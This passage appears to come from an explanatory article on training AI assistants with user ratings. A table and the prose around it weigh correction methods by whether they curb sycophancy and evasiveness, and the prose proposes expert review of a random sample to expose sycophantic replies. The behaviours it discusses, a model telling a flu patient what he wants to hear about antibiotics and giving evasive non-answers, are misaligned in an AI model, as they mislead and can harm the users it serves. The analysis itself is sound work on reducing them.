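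The obvious weakness is that someone must be able to check success, which is much harder for personal advice than for code or bookings. The check must also count a non-answer as a failure, as the mathematics checker did.

### Sycophancy, evasiveness or noise

| Correction | Sycophancy | Evasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out trolls | No, if most users share the bias | No |
| Relabelling flagged replies | Partly: it stops punishing unwelcome truths but misses falsehoods that please | Only if someone flags the non-answer and the labeller counts it as a failure |
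| Inverse-probability weighting | No | No, unless the company can estimate how silent users felt |
| Asking a random sample | No | Partly: it reaches users who would have left without complaining |
| Rating after the outcome | Yes, where the outcome exposes the falsehood | Rarely, since users don't see what they missed |
| A minimum of task success | Yes, where someone can check the answer | Yes, if a non-answer fails the check |

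Troll filters and weighting only make the ratings a cleaner measure of what users like. That helps when users can judge the answer for themselves, as a programmer can when the code won't run. It could even harm the flu patient, because the model would learn more quickly from cleaner ratings that he prefers to hear about antibiotics.

A company could fairly cheaply ask a random sample of users whether they got what they needed and have an expert check the same replies. The replies that users liked but the expert rejected would show where the assistant is being sycophantic, and a complaint log leaves these out.
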